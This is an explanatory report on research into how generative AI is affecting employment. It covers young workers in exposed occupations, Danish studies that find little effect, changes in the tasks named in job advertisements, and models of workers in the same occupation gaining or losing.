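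A general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group falls from 400 to 300, a 25 per cent fall, although nobody has been dismissed. Older groups stay level because younger colleagues age into them. Advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations also fell roughly in parallel. If employers were replacing beginners with AI while still seeking experienced judgement, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones.

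Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but barely exposed. They conceded that, after adjusting for changes within each firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. Other causes therefore probably explain some of the earlier fall. By mid-2026 the gap had kept widening for years after rates peaked, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone. A similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that need no degree also makes the ageing explanation less likely.

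The pandemic accounts for only part of the fall. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, but had lost that gain by November 2022. They then fell to roughly 17 points below their pre-pandemic position.

Education is a more serious complication. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 to 9 points. The adjustment may remove the effect of a separate problem in the graduate job market, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. It may also remove part of AI's own effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The two effects cannot be separated with these data.

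ADP's clients may also not be typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap for young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration. The evidence that young people's employment fell is therefore strongest in office industries, and the size of the fall across the whole economy is uncertain.

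Two St. Louis Fed papers from the same month in 2026 emphasize different causes of young people's difficulties in the job market. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* attributes these difficulties to a market in which firms do little hiring or firing. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in the bank's region to "AI job demand".

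### Studies that find little effect

Massenkoff and McCrory's March 2026 paper for Anthropic compared unemployment between the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and workers with none. Observed exposure counts tasks people do with Claude. The unemployment gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so the result rules out anything like a white-collar recession but not a small effect.

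Unemployment is also a poor measure for people looking for their first job, because the survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their previous job and many new entrants have none. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started jobs each month. The rate at which they started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to study.

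The strongest evidence of little effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of AI chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction two years after ChatGPT's launch, for both workers and workplaces. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the study, reports the same result for early-career jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that early-career employment declined in Denmark, but that AI adoption did not drive the decline.

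The Danish and American results may both be right. The Danish results end about two years after ChatGPT's launch, around the time the American decline became significant after firm-level adjustment, and they predate today's AI agents. The number of workers affected may also be small. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that fewer than 10 per cent of American workers are in occupations with an exposure of 0.4 or more on its measure, so even a large effect on them would barely show in national totals.

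The Danish evidence also shows that jobs can change while pay and hours do not. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers were creating new tasks in generating content, overseeing AI and connecting it to existing systems. Overseeing AI calls for judgement, but the Danish workers who took on such tasks did not earn more on average.

### How job advertisements changed

If employers are shifting towards the supposedly safe skills, the change should appear in their job advertisements. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model extracted between three and ten tasks from each advertisement, and another labelled them E0, E1 or E2. The researchers scored each advertisement by applying the beta measure to its tasks, giving specialised tasks double weight.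 In their examples, an advertisement for a technical consultant scores 0.87 and one for a shop assistant scores 0.07.

The average score peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered. It can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they rewrite the jobs they still advertise. Let *w* be a job type's share of advertisements and *E* its exposure, with 0 for 2021 and 1 for a later date. Then the change in average exposure is the sum over all job types of

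(*w*₁ − *w*₀) × *E*₀ + *w*₀ × (*E*₁ − *E*₀) + (*w*₁ − *w*₀) × (*E*₁ − *E*₀)

Suppose half of all job advertisements are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for carers, with an exposure of 0.2. Later, only 40 per cent are for analysts, and employers have rewritten the analyst job so that its exposure is 0.5. The average exposure falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The shift from analyst to carer advertisements accounts for −0.04 of the change, the rewriting for −0.05, and the overlap between the two for +0.01.

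The table shows how much each part contributed from the third quarter of 2023, ignoring whether it raised or lowered exposure.

| Advertisements | Shift between jobs | Rewritten tasks | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

Employers have rewritten jobs as well as advertising different ones, but the total change is small. Average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. Among senior jobs, the shift away from exposed work began in the second quarter of 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

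Wang and colleagues found that employers dropped exposed tasks, but because they report tasks by exposure label, it is unclear whether the replacements need judgement. Their instructions make this harder to tell, because the model had to label a task E0 (not exposed) if it involved substantial in-person contact, physical work or a decision that only a licensed person may make. An employer who added client meetings would therefore lower a job's exposure score even if AI could handle the clients well.

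Senior job advertisements also describe more exposed work than junior ones, with average scores of 0.58 and 0.43. This is true even within the same occupation. So low exposure does not by itself explain why employers are keeping experienced workers.

Revelio Labs, a labour-data firm, found in June 2025 that employers were cutting routine duties, such as running marketing campaigns and handling reservations, from jobs they still advertised. LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026) examined 75 million advertisements from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, and found that employers increasingly asked for judgement, decision-making and leadership, together with AI and data skills. This is the most direct support for the claim that demand is moving towards judgement. But the data cover only 2018 to 2023, so most of them predate generative AI, and an employer can add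 "good judgement" to an advertisement without paying or testing for it.

Demand has also grown for work rated as vulnerable to AI. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026) describes research by Suraj Srinivasan in which advertisements for structured, repetitive occupations fell by 13 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, while demand for more analytical, technical or creative jobs grew by 20 per cent. Demand can evidently rise for work that AI can speed up. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), the tasks becoming more common in AI-related advertisements on the freelance site Upwork are mostly finished products, such as a video, or whole business functions, such as managing a marketing campaign.

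The American pattern is also not universal. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, found that the work advertised within occupations became more exposed to AI after late 2023. Average exposure across all advertisements fell only because employers advertised relatively fewer jobs in exposed occupations.

### Why two workers in one occupation can fare differently

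Averages for an occupation can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, start from the fact that whoever holds a job must do all of its tasks, including those they are bad at. When AI takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others. Workers who were hired for their skill at the automated task lose, and those who were held back by being bad at it gain.

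In this example, two lawyers each spend half their time on documents and half with clients. The figures are invented, and the sums simplify Freund and Mann's model by treating a lawyer's value as an average over the hours worked.

| | Value per hour, documents | Value per hour, clients | Average before AI | Average once AI does the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | $120 | $60 | $90 | $60 |
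| Lawyer B | $60 | $120 | $90 | $120 |

Both lawyers have the same job title, exposure to AI and starting value. Once AI does the documents, A is worth a third less and B a third more, while the average for the occupation is still $90. If A could earn $80 elsewhere, A would leave. A third person, worth $110 an hour with clients but $30 with documents, would have averaged $70 as a lawyer and might have chosen an $80 job instead. That person now gains by becoming a lawyer.

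Freund and Mann estimated how such skills are distributed from the wages and job changes of Americans whom a government survey has followed since 1979. They grouped O*NET's tasks into 38 categories and found that workers spend more than half their time on a single category in only 2 per cent of occupations. They then projected the effects of language models automating the most exposed tasks. In office and administrative jobs, people who specialise in processing information would leave and lose pay, while those who are good at dealing with customers and coordinating others would stay and gain. People who move into these jobs from elsewhere would gain the most.

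The argument that AI can help some workers in an occupation and hurt others holds whichever task it takes over. The prediction that workers with interpersonal skills will gain is weaker, because it relies on the 2023 ratings to identify the tasks AI will automate. Under the rules for those ratings, tasks with much human contact counted as unexposed, yet customer service ranks near the top for observed exposure. If AI took over the client work in the example and left the documents, A would gain and B would lose.

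Employment data offer some support for the idea of bundles. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI cut its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. Employment held up better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, apparently because workers could move their effort to the others. The data end in 2023 and mostly concern older kinds of AI.

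### Judgement or experience?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues came closest to testing which skills protect workers. They scored occupations for codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, and for tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, and experienced workers' employment grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. After adjustment for education, only the second pattern remained statistically significant.

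Tacit knowledge may include judgement, but the index cannot measure it separately. The index consists mainly of the experience and on-the-job training that an occupation requires, together with activities such as resolving conflicts and coaching. An occupation can score highly because its workers must make hard decisions, or because they need years to learn how a machine behaves. The codified index includes analysing data, so on this evidence some analytical work is among the skills losing ground.

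Experienced workers also have an advantage that has little to do with skill: they already have a job. When firms hire and dismiss few people, current staff keep their jobs while people looking for work have to wait. If nobody hires a 23-year-old, payroll records don't show whether that person has excellent or poor judgement. Employers may also keep senior staff because they know the clients, or because the law requires a qualified person to sign off the work.

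None of this evidence isolates ethical reasoning. A direct test would measure judgement or ethical reasoning in workers of the same age and experience in the same occupation, then track which of them employers hire and keep after adopting AI. Payroll records and job advertisements don't allow that comparison because neither shows how well a particular person makes decisions.
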